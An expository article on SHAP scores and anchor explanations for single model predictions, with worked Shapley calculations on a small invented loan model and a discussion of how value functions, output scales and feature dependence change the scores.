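# SHAP scores and anchor explanations for individual model predictions

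## Two ways to explain a single prediction

SHAP and anchors are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each input feature a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and an average one. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. An anchor is a short if-then rule, drawn from the input's own values, under which the model almost always gives the same output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed this method in full in *Anchors*. The two explanations of a prediction can seem to conflict, often because SHAP measures how much each feature contributed, while an anchor identifies feature values that are almost always enough to produce the same output.

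### Models, features and instances

A model here is a function that takes a list of feature values, such as an applicant's income, age and debts, and returns a number, such as a risk score, or a label, such as "approve". The instance is the single input whose prediction someone wants to explain. In their general form, both methods treat the model as a black box: they ignore its internal weights or rules, submit inputs and record outputs. Each such run is a model call. Since model calls are the only way to learn about a black box, they are the natural unit for measuring the computation an explanation requires.

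A method that needs only model calls works on a neural network as well as on a set of decision trees. This is useful because, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) noted in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, staff can keep reading the kind of explanation they already know when their organisation replaces its model with a better one of a different type. The alternative is to use only models simple enough to read directly. Lundberg and Lee grant that a simple model is its own best explanation, but on large datasets the most accurate models are often complex. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) also pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can take in even a linear model when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to the prediction.

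Some of the demand for explanations comes from regulated industries, where a firm must answer for its model's output. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. Without an explanation, unlawful discrimination or underpriced risk can go unnoticed. The paper also summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which an insurer might deploy a complex system only alongside a tool such as Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP) or LIME (a forerunner of both methods). Under this guidance, insurers should also recognise the tools' limits.

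SHAP scores and anchors are both local explanations, which means they explain one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. The distinction hardly matters for a linear model, because one list of coefficients relates the features to the output for every input. Complex models have no such summary, but Lundberg and Lee (2016) observed in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that the relationships between features and output are easier to describe for a single prediction.

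A local finding may not hold for the model as a whole. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a loan to an applicant whose debts are low relative to income but whose income is below the model's threshold. Income alone explains this refusal well, because the model will probably refuse any other applicant with the same income. Income may still be a poor guide across all applicants if the outcomes depend on income and debt in combination. Conversely, a feature that matters a great deal to the model overall may play no part in a given prediction.

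### A score for every feature, or a set of values that is enough

SHAP is a feature attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the idea with a passenger on the Titanic, an adult woman travelling third class. Without any information about a passenger, the model predicts a 32% chance of survival; for this passenger, it predicts 67%. Her sex accounts for all of the upward push, while travelling third class lowers the prediction and being an adult lowers it slightly. Attribution gives every feature a sign and a size, including features that push against the overall change.

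Such a list always depends on a comparison, here with the 32%, and on how the method runs the model when it treats a feature as unknown. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues that shows how much the assumptions matter. Across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the features in the same order of importance. An attribution therefore means little without the name of the method and its settings.

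The other kind of answer is a sufficient reason, a set of the instance's own feature values that is enough to produce the output. Under the strict definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), if the features in the set keep their actual values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Anchors only require the prediction to stay the same with high probability. The user picks the threshold in advance; Ribeiro and colleagues used 95%. For a model that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad, one of their anchors has a single condition: if the borrower's FICO score (a widely used American credit score) is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan.

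Relaxing the definition makes sense because strict sufficient reasons are often too long to be useful. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research in which people could handle only about four or five interacting variables. A rule with two conditions that holds 95% of the time may serve a loan officer better than a rule with fifteen that always holds. But it may mislead the officer in the other 5% of cases, and the officer can't tell from the rule which cases those are.

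A sufficient reason is a set of features, none of which is given a sign or a size. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) classes anchors and their strict counterparts together as explanation by feature selection, in which a feature is either in the set or out of it. Leaving a feature out means only that the set suffices without it, and another set might include it.

In a small example, Štrumbelj and Kononenko ask why the expression "1 OR 1" has the value 1. If either value is hidden alone, the result is still 1, so testing one value at a time wrongly suggests that neither matters. They trace this error to earlier general explanation methods, which altered features one at a time and so missed any redundancy between them. Their own method looks at every subset of the features. If both values are unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. The actual result is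 1, and the method divides the difference equally, giving 1/8 to each value. In terms of sufficient reasons, the same expression has two explanations, "the first value is 1" and "the second value is 1". Each is complete on its own and leaves out the other value.

### LIME

Both SHAP and anchors began as responses to LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour near the instance and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

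The procedure starts by describing the instance as a row of on/off switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch stands for the presence of a word; for an image, each stands for a patch of similar pixels. The model itself may work on something quite different, such as numerical codes for words. LIME then makes several thousand altered copies of the instance by turning random selections of switches off, calls the model on each copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Finally it looks for the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

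Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here z′ is an altered copy written as switches, z is the same copy in the form the model accepts, and f(z) is the model's output. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the instance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

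Even a rough explanation of this kind can expose a bad model that scores well on held-out data. One test case was a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

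LIME's weak point is how the neighbourhood is defined. Someone has to choose the distance, the width σ and the way of making altered copies, and Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME makes its choices by rule of thumb. As a result, the coefficients need not add up to the prediction. In their 2016 note, Lundberg and Lee explained one prediction of a decision tree with ten features, first with LIME's weighting and then with one derived from game theory, and some features that counted for the prediction under one weighting counted against it under the other. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still warns clinical researchers that LIME's results vary with the sampling and the neighbourhood size, and that, unlike SHAP's, they do not sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

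LIME's inventors raised a different objection. A linear explanation holds only near the instance it explains, and it doesn't show how far from that instance it still holds. In their example, a sentiment model predicts that "This movie is not bad" is positive, and a reader of the LIME explanation might conclude that "not" is a positive word, although it isn't positive in a sentence containing "not good". The anchor for the first sentence is the pair "not" and "bad". If both words are present, the model will almost always predict "positive". If either is missing, the reader knows that the rule does not apply.

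The two objections led to different methods. SHAP keeps LIME's additive form but replaces the rule-of-thumb weights with ones that follow from stated axioms. Anchors drop the linear form, though they still test the model on altered copies of the input, as LIME does.

### Where the methods came from

SHAP is based on the Shapley value. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to assess a player's prospects in a game with many players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions of any classifier, treating feature values as the players and using sampling to avoid working through every subset. Lundberg and Lee built on that work in a 2016 note,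 under the name "expectation Shapley values". In their 2017 paper, they renamed the quantity SHAP and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, shared one additive form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, proposed anchors under the name "anchor LIME". They gave an example from census data in which a model almost always predicts an income of $50,000 or less for anyone not educated beyond high school. In their 2018 paper, they dropped LIME from the name and introduced a more efficient search for anchors.

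### A small loan model

An invented loan model, small enough to write out in full, makes it possible to check both methods by hand. It has three features, each either 0 or 1:

- I is 1 if the applicant has a high income.
- H is 1 if the applicant has a clean credit history.
- C is 1 if the applicant has lived at the current address for a long time.

The model computes a score:

score = 10 + 20I + 10H + 30IH + 4C

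The term 30IH adds 30 points only when income and credit history are both 1. The lender approves the loan at a score of 50 or more. The three features are independent, and each is as likely to be 0 as 1, so all eight combinations of values are equally common.

| I (high income) | H (clean history) | C (long at address) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | refused |
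| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 24 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 34 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 74 | approved |

The instance is the applicant in the last row, who has I = H = C = 1, a score of 74 and an approved loan. The average score over all eight rows is 34.5, so this applicant scores 39.5 points above average.

Someone might want to explain either the score of 74 or the decision to approve the loan. An attribution can explain either one, provided the decision is first coded as a number, such as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An anchor fits the decision more naturally because it is tested by whether the output stays the same, and the score can change from 74 to 70 while the loan is still approved.

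We don't have such a table for a real model. With thirty yes/no features it would have more than a billion rows, and a method that can only call the model can sample only a tiny fraction of them. Unlike the features in the loan model, real features are also seldom independent. For example, people with high incomes may well be more likely to have clean credit histories. Sarpong and Commey note that two standard ways of treating an unknown feature, one that accounts for its links with the known features and one that ignores them, agree when the features are independent but can give different scores when they are not.

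## How a SHAP score is calculated

The Shapley value divides a total among the players of a cooperative game, which has a payoff for every group of players. A model is not such a game by default, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. It needs a complete list of feature values, so SHAP needs a rule that assigns a number to every group of features, including groups that leave out most features.

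### The value function

The value function, v(S), is the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. It equals the model's actual output for the instance when all features are known, and the base value, where the explanation starts, when none are.

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output given the instance's values for the features in S. In the loan model this is easy to work out. The applicant has a high income, and the four high-income rows of the table have scores of 30, 34, 70 and 74, so v(I) is their average, 52. If the clean credit history is known as well, only the scores of 70 and 74 remain, and v(IH) = 72. The full list is:

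| Known features | none | I | H | C | I, H | I, C | H, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 34.5 | 52 | 47 | 36.5 | 72 | 54 | 49 | 74 |

The marginal contribution of a feature i to a set S is the change in v when i joins the set, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Chen and colleagues compare it to the extra profit a company makes when one more employee joins the group at work. The contribution can depend on which features are already in the set. In the loan model, a high income adds 17.5 points when nothing else is known (52 − 34.5) but 25 points when the clean history is already known (72 − 47). The difference comes from the joint term, 30IH, whose expected value rises by 7.5 points in the first case and by 15 in the second.

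### The Shapley formula

Since a feature has many marginal contributions, one for each set it could join, SHAP takes a weighted average of them:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP score of feature i, n is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set. The exclamation mark is the factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature, and 1/3 for the set of two. For income, the calculation runs as follows:

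| S | Weight | Marginal contribution of I | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 52 − 34.5 = 17.5 | 5.83 |
| H | 1/6 | 72 − 47 = 25 | 4.17 |
| C | 1/6 | 54 − 36.5 = 17.5 | 2.92 |
| H, C | 1/3 | 74 − 49 = 25 | 8.33 |

The products add up to 21.25. The same calculation gives 16.25 for credit history and 2 for time at the address. The three scores add up to 39.5, the difference between the applicant's 74 and the average of 34.5.

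The weights look odd until one thinks of the features as arriving one at a time. Suppose they arrive in random order, and each feature receives the change in v at the moment it arrives. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | I | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, H, C | 17.5 | 20 | 2 |
| I, C, H | 17.5 | 20 | 2 |
| H, I, C | 25 | 12.5 | 2 |
| H, C, I | 25 | 12.5 | 2 |
| C, I, H | 17.5 | 20 | 2 |
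| C, H, I | 25 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Average | 21.25 | 16.25 | 2 |

The averages are the SHAP scores. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the weight of a set S in the formula is the probability that the members of S, and no others, arrive before feature i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so this happens in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders. In the table, H alone precedes I in one order out of six, so the set {H} has a weight of 1/6.

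Each row of the table adds up to 39.5 because every order starts at 34.5 and ends at 74, so the averages also add up to 39.5. Other weights don't always preserve this total. The Banzhaf value, another method from game theory, gives every set the same weight. If a game has a payoff of 1 only when all three players take part, each player adds 1 to just one of the four groups it could join, so the Banzhaf value gives each player 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the payoff unassigned. The Shapley value assigns the full payoff by giving each player 1/3.

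### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Averaging over orders seems fair, but so might other rules. Lundberg and Lee's case for the Shapley value is that it follows from a few requirements. They use a row of switches x′, as LIME does, in which x′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. The explanation is a base value φ₀ plus one number φᵢ for each feature. It should have these properties:

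- Local accuracy: f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ. The base value and the scores of the features present add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0.
- Consistency: take two models, f and f′, with value functions v and v′ for the same instance. If v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) is at least as large as v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every set S without i, then feature i's score under f′ is at least as large as its score under f.

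Missingness concerns features absent from the instance, such as a word that does not occur in the text, not features that the model ignores. It has no effect in the loan model because even an applicant with I = 0 has a known income. If the lender raised the joint term from 30IH to 50IH, a high income would add more to every set, so by consistency its score could not fall. It would rise from 21.25 to 28.75.

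Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that only the Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem relies on Young's 1985 proof that the Shapley value is the only division in cooperative games that is efficient, strongly monotonic and symmetric. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy, and strong monotonicity to consistency. Symmetry requires that two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their list because they believed consistency implied it.

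A scoring method can treat identical features differently even if its scores add up to the full gap and no feature's score falls when all its marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) showed this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with a method that always adds the features in one fixed order. It meets both conditions because each score is a single marginal contribution. For example, suppose the model is just the term 30IH, where I is income and H is credit history, and income is always added first. Adding income raises the expected output from 7.5 to 15, and adding credit history raises it from 15 to 30. Income therefore gets 7.5 points and credit history gets 15, although the two play the same part in the model.

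In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) gives a similar counterexample and proves a corrected theorem, which states that the Shapley values are the only explanation with local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry, provided that the last two conditions apply only to the features present in the instance. Van Batenburg also found that the weights printed in the 2017 theorem are wrong. In one small example, the gap is 2 but the printed formula gives scores that add up to 1. The formula given above, which Lundberg and Lee print earlier in their 2017 paper, has the right weights. These errors do not affect the scores that SHAP assigns, but anyone who cites the theorem should include symmetry.

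Shapley's original axioms, which Sarpong and Commey set out, show most clearly why there is only one solution. They are efficiency, symmetry, additivity (the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores) and the dummy axiom (a player who never adds anything gets nothing). The proof starts with simple games in which a particular team of players earns 1 if all its members take part, and nothing otherwise. Players outside the team add nothing, so they get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally. Every other game with v(none) = 0 can be written as a weighted sum of these team games in exactly one way, so additivity fixes its scores.

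For the loan applicant, the sum minus the base value has four parts: 17.5 points for the team {I}, 12.5 for {H}, 2 for {C} and 7.5 for {I, H}. Splitting the last part equally between income and credit history gives scores of 17.5 + 3.75 = 21.25 for income and 12.5 + 3.75 = 16.25 for credit history, as before.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem settles how to divide the gap for any given v, but not which v to use, and a single model and instance allow many. Sundararajan and Najmi list several that researchers had already used to explain predictions, and find that they give very different scores. They therefore consider the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes too far, because the result does hold for each v, but it can't justify a particular set of scores without a separate argument for the value function used to calculate them.

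Chen and colleagues stress that the axioms always hold for the game, but not necessarily for the model. For example, the dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero to a feature that never changes v. A feature that the model never uses may still change v if v accounts for its correlation with features that the model does use. Someone checking a lending model for the influence of a protected characteristic would want to know whether the method guarantees zero to every feature the model doesn't use, or only to features that never change v.

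*Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about zero scores in general. In one variant, v(S) is the model's expected output after an intervention sets the features in S to the instance's values. A feature gets zero if intervening on it never changes that expectation. In another variant, v(S) measures the prediction error of a model restricted to the features in S, so a feature's score reflects how much it helps accuracy rather than how it moves one prediction.

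### Linear models

For a linear model, the whole calculation shrinks to one line. Let f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and suppose that v fills in each withheld feature with its average. Because the model is linear, averaging the output over background data gives the same result. When feature j joins any set, its average is replaced with its actual value, and v changes by wⱼ times the difference. The change is the same in every order of arrival, so it is also the SHAP score:

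φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

A SHAP score therefore depends on the feature's value as well as its coefficient. A feature with a large coefficient gets a score of zero if the instance has the average value for it. Chen and colleagues also consider the simpler attribution wⱼxⱼ, which implicitly compares the instance with an input whose value is 0. This may be a poor comparison because zero often has no special meaning.

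The corollary on linear models in Lundberg and Lee's paper wrongly gives the base value as the intercept b. The correct base value is the average prediction, which is b plus the sum of each coefficient times its feature's mean. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) correctly states the matching requirement, which is that the contributions add up to the prediction minus the expected value of f.

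The loan model without its joint term shows the error of starting from the intercept. The score is then 10 + 20I + 10H + 4C, which is 44 for the applicant and 27 on average. The SHAP scores are 10, 5 and 2, which add up to 17. Adding 17 to the average gives 44, as it should, but adding it to the intercept of 10 gives 27, so local accuracy fails. The intercept works only when the products of the coefficients and feature means add up to zero, for example when every feature has a mean of zero.

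### Reading a score

This applicant exceeds the average by 39.5 points. The Shapley rule assigns 21.25 of those points to the high income, and this is income's SHAP score. With a low income, the applicant would lose 50 points, falling from 74 to 24. The loss is larger than the SHAP score partly because the score compares a high income with an average over high and low incomes, and partly because a low income would also remove the joint term.

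Changing one feature can alter the scores of the others. Suppose the applicant's credit history were not clean, with everything else the same. The model's output would fall by 40 points, from 74 to 34. The SHAP score for history would fall by only 32.5 points, from 16.25 to −16.25. The score for income would fall by the other 7.5 points, from 21.25 to 13.75.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses patient data to show how SHAP scores can be misread. A common plot puts a feature's value on one axis and its SHAP score on the other. The plot for age shows how the prediction changes with age only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Each score then depends only on its own feature. In the paper's example, the prediction follows a quite different curve from the one in the plot, which a doctor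 might not realize.

A SHAP score is also not evidence that a feature causes the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) considers a prediction of diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and recent carbohydrate intake. High carbohydrate intake gets a negative Shapley value because both diabetes and a large meal can raise blood glucose. If the patient has just eaten, the meal explains the high reading, and diabetes becomes less likely. The negative value correctly describes how the information about intake affects the prediction, but it doesn't mean that eating carbohydrates protects against diabetes. Telling the two apart requires causal knowledge that the model's outputs don't contain.

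A high SHAP score does not guarantee an outcome. In the loan example, income has the largest score, but the lender refuses half of the applicants with a high income.

### Interactions that the scores hide

The three SHAP scores don't show that income and credit history interact, because each score is only a feature's total. The joint term 30IH is worth 30 points to this applicant and 7.5 points on average, so it accounts for 22.5 points of the gap. SHAP splits this equally, giving 11.25 points to each feature. Income gets another 10 points from 20I, for a total of 21.25, and credit history gets another 5 points from 10H, for a total of 16.25.

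A different model could produce exactly the same explanation:

score = −5 + 42.5I + 32.5H + 4C

A second model with no joint term also gives this applicant 74 points, with the same average of 34.5 and the same SHAP scores of 21.25, 16.25 and 2. But an otherwise identical applicant with a low income would score 31.5 under this model and 24 under the original. Someone who saw only the explanation could not tell which model had produced it.

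Local accuracy requires the scores to add up only when every feature is known. When only some are known, the sum can differ from the model's value for that set. For example, the base value plus income's score is 55.75, while v(I) is 52. The difference of 3.75 is income's half of the 7.5 points that belong to the team {I, H}. Game theorists call the amount that belongs to each team a Harsanyi dividend. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) gives the general rule that a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in the dividends of all the teams it belongs to. With many features and large teams, a score may combine many of these shares.

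One remedy is to report the interactions separately. The SHAP software library can do this for models built from decision trees. It returns a table with each feature's main effect on the diagonal and the interactions between pairs elsewhere. For the loan applicant the table is:

| | I | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 17.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| H | 3.75 | 12.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each row adds up to the feature's SHAP score. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, which scores sets of features up to a chosen size as well as single features. With a maximum size of two, the pair {I, H} gets its own score of 7.5, leaving income with 17.5 and history with 12.5.

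Neither method recovers the 30 in the model's formula. Learning that income is high already raises the expected value of the joint term from 7.5 to 15, and this increase counts toward income's main effect. Only the last 7.5 points require knowledge of both features. The explanations also get long quickly, since thirty features form 435 pairs.

### Which output to explain

So far the scores have explained the applicant's 74 points. The applicant may care more about the approval. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the base value is 0.25, because the lender approves two of the eight equally common kinds of applicant. Knowing either the high income or the clean history raises v to 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. Time at the address makes no difference. The SHAP scores for the two outputs are:

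| Output | Base value | I | H | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 34.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 | 2 | 74 |
| Decision | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |

Income matters more than history for the score, but the two matter equally for the decision. Time at the address contributes only to the score. Both explanations are correct, but a lender who gave an applicant the explanation of the score would not be giving the reasons for the decision.

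In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) show that the SHAP scores for a decision jump at the cut-off. Two applicants with almost the same features, one just above the cut-off and one just below, can receive very different explanations.

For many classifiers, the user can also choose whether to explain a probability p or its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, but probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so near either end a large change in log-odds changes the probability only slightly. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example in which two redundant cues support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a considerable loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an explanation of the probability makes both cues look unimportant.

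Switching between log-odds and probabilities does more than rescale the scores, because v is an average and its value depends on which quantity is averaged. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a case in which the log-odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4, so their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 and 0.98. Their average is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only about 1.05. This difference matters for the reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. The paper's method for producing these reasons averages log-odds and compares the applicant with a reference applicant who passes. Averaging probabilities would define a different game, which could produce different scores.

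Even the sign of a score can change when SHAP explains a probability instead of the weighted total behind it. Kumar and Chandran study models that add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. One such model is a probit model with an intercept of 1 and two independent, normally distributed features. Both features have a coefficient of 1 and a mean of 0, and their standard deviations are 2 and 1. When both features are at their means, the SHAP scores for the total are zero, as the linear formula requires. Kumar and Chandran's formulas for the probability give a base value of 0.66, a prediction of 0.84, and scores of about 0.135 and 0.048.

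The scores are positive because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. Above-average totals therefore raise the probability by less than below-average totals lower it. Learning that a feature has its average value rules out both extremes, which raises the expected probability. If the first feature were slightly below its mean, its score would be negative for the total but still positive for the probability.

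The ranking of features can also change depending on whether the scores explain a model's probability or its log-odds. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares summary plots for these two outputs of one model and finds the important features in a different order. The paper describes probability as often the more useful scale for communicating scientific findings, and log-odds as the natural scale of the model's raw output. Using log-odds does not remove interactions between features. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* measured how well a sum of separate feature scores fits a model's outputs when different sets of features are present. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the median R² (the share of the variation that the fit accounts for) was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log-odds.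 Both figures are low, though they are not directly comparable because they describe fits to different quantities.

Users often make this choice without noticing, because the software has a default. According to its documentation, the SHAP library's explainer for tree models uses the model's raw output unless the user asks for something else. The raw output is the log-odds for a classifier built with the XGBoost library, but a probability for a random forest built with the scikit-learn library. An analyst who replaces one model with the other may be comparing scores in different units. To get a probability from an XGBoost explanation, the analyst has to add all the scores to the base value and then convert the total. Converting the scores one by one gives numbers that do not add up to the prediction.

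## How SHAP treats a feature whose value is withheld

The loan applicant's SHAP scores were calculated from values such as v(I), the prediction when only income is known. Lundberg and Lee point out that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so SHAP has to simulate not knowing the withheld features, usually by running the model with substitute values and averaging the outputs.

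One way around the problem is to train a separate model for every set of features, as an older method for linear regression does. Thirty features would require more than a billion models, and the result would no longer explain the one model the lender uses. In nearly all current work, researchers keep the model fixed and debate which values to substitute.

### Three value functions

In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the instance, S is the set of known features and R is the set of withheld ones. A capital X stands for a random member of the population, E for an average, and b for a fixed reference input.

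- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The loan applicant's scores so far come from the conditional value function, where v(I) was the average score of everyone with a high income. The withheld features therefore take the values that tend to accompany a high income. Some papers call this value function observational.

The marginal value function, also called the interventional value function, keeps the applicant's high income and takes the other values from people picked at random, regardless of their incomes. These people make up the background data, usually a sample of the training data. Each person supplies all the withheld values together, which preserves relationships among the withheld features but not between known and withheld features.

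The baseline value function takes the withheld values from a single reference input, such as an applicant whose features are all zero. It needs only one model call per set of features. If we calculate baseline scores using each member of the background data as the reference input and average them, we get the marginal scores.

In the 2017 SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP scores by the conditional value function. To estimate it, they assume that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal value function. Much of the later dispute is over whether the marginal version is a convenient approximation or the better definition. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for tree models, use the marginal version by default.

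### The same applicant in a different population

The conditional and marginal versions agree when features are independent, but can differ when they are dependent. Suppose everyone with a high income has a clean credit history, and nobody else does. Half of the applicants have a high income, and time at the address is still independent of both income and credit history. Only four kinds of applicant now exist, with scores of 10, 14, 70 and 74, and the average is 42. The model hasn't changed, so our applicant still scores 74.

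| Known features | none | I | H | C | I, H | I, C | H, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional v | 42 | 72 | 72 | 44 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Marginal v | 42 | 52 | 47 | 44 | 72 | 54 | 49 | 74 |
| Baseline v (all zeros) | 10 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 70 | 34 | 24 | 74 |

Putting each row through the Shapley formula gives three explanations of one prediction:

| Value function | Base value | I | H | C |
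|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 42 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Marginal | 42 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Baseline (all zeros) | 10 | 35 | 25 | 4 |

Under the conditional version, the value of either income or history determines the other. Whichever arrives first raises v by 30 points and the other adds nothing, so they share the 30 equally. Under the marginal version, a high income arriving first adds only 10 points, because half of the borrowed credit histories are poor. Income then gets a larger score than history because the formula gives it 20 points on its own and history only 10. The all-zero baseline produces larger scores because it compares the applicant with the worst possible applicant, who scores 10.

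We can also get the marginal scores by averaging over baselines. Against the two kinds of applicant with a low income and a poor history, income scores 35 and history scores 25. Against the other two kinds, both features score 0 because the applicant matches them on both. The averages are 17.5 for income and 12.5 for history.

All three sets are correct Shapley divisions, each for its own v, so the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

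Even the word "marginal" is ambiguous. Some methods draw each withheld feature from a different person, which also breaks the links among the withheld features. In this population, that would give scores of 21.25, 16.25 and 2, the same as if income and history were independent. The base value would be 34.5, although the average applicant now scores 42. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, list this as one of eight variants that differ only in how they define an absent feature.

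### Credit for features the model never reads

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional scores can credit a feature that has no effect on the model. Their example model outputs the square of y and does not use a second feature, x. Nearly all inputs have x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2 equally often. Very rarely, both features equal 5. For that rare input the output is 25, while the average is about 2.5. Because x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, learning either value alone raises the expected output to 25. The two features therefore split the gap of 22.5 evenly, and x gets 11.25 points.

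The same thing happened in a model they trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model was linear and used only three of the features, but the other seven also got non-zero conditional scores.

Conditional scores can also move in the opposite direction to the model's output. In another of their examples, the output is 100x + y, and the only inputs (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output by one point, but the conditional score of y falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so it is good evidence of a high output.

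The third complaint concerns sparse data. Suppose that no two people in the training data share an exact income, age or balance. Then any one of these values matches only the person being explained, so v(S) equals the full prediction for every non-empty S, and every feature gets the same score. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause such a tie. Averaging over people with similar rather than identical values helps, but the scores then depend on how similar they have to be. Estimating the conditional average by a better method than raw matching can reduce this problem, but it can't remove the credit given to features the model doesn't read, because that credit follows from the definition.

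In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. In the real world, income and credit history may share many causes. Inside the program, the only causal relation that matters is that the inputs determine the output. If a clerk overwrites the income field, the credit history field stays as it was. The effect of fixing some inputs is therefore found by averaging the output over the usual values of the others, without adjusting those values for the fixed inputs, which is the marginal formula. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP by the marginal formula they used as an approximation, and attempts to estimate the conditional version more accurately make SHAP worse.

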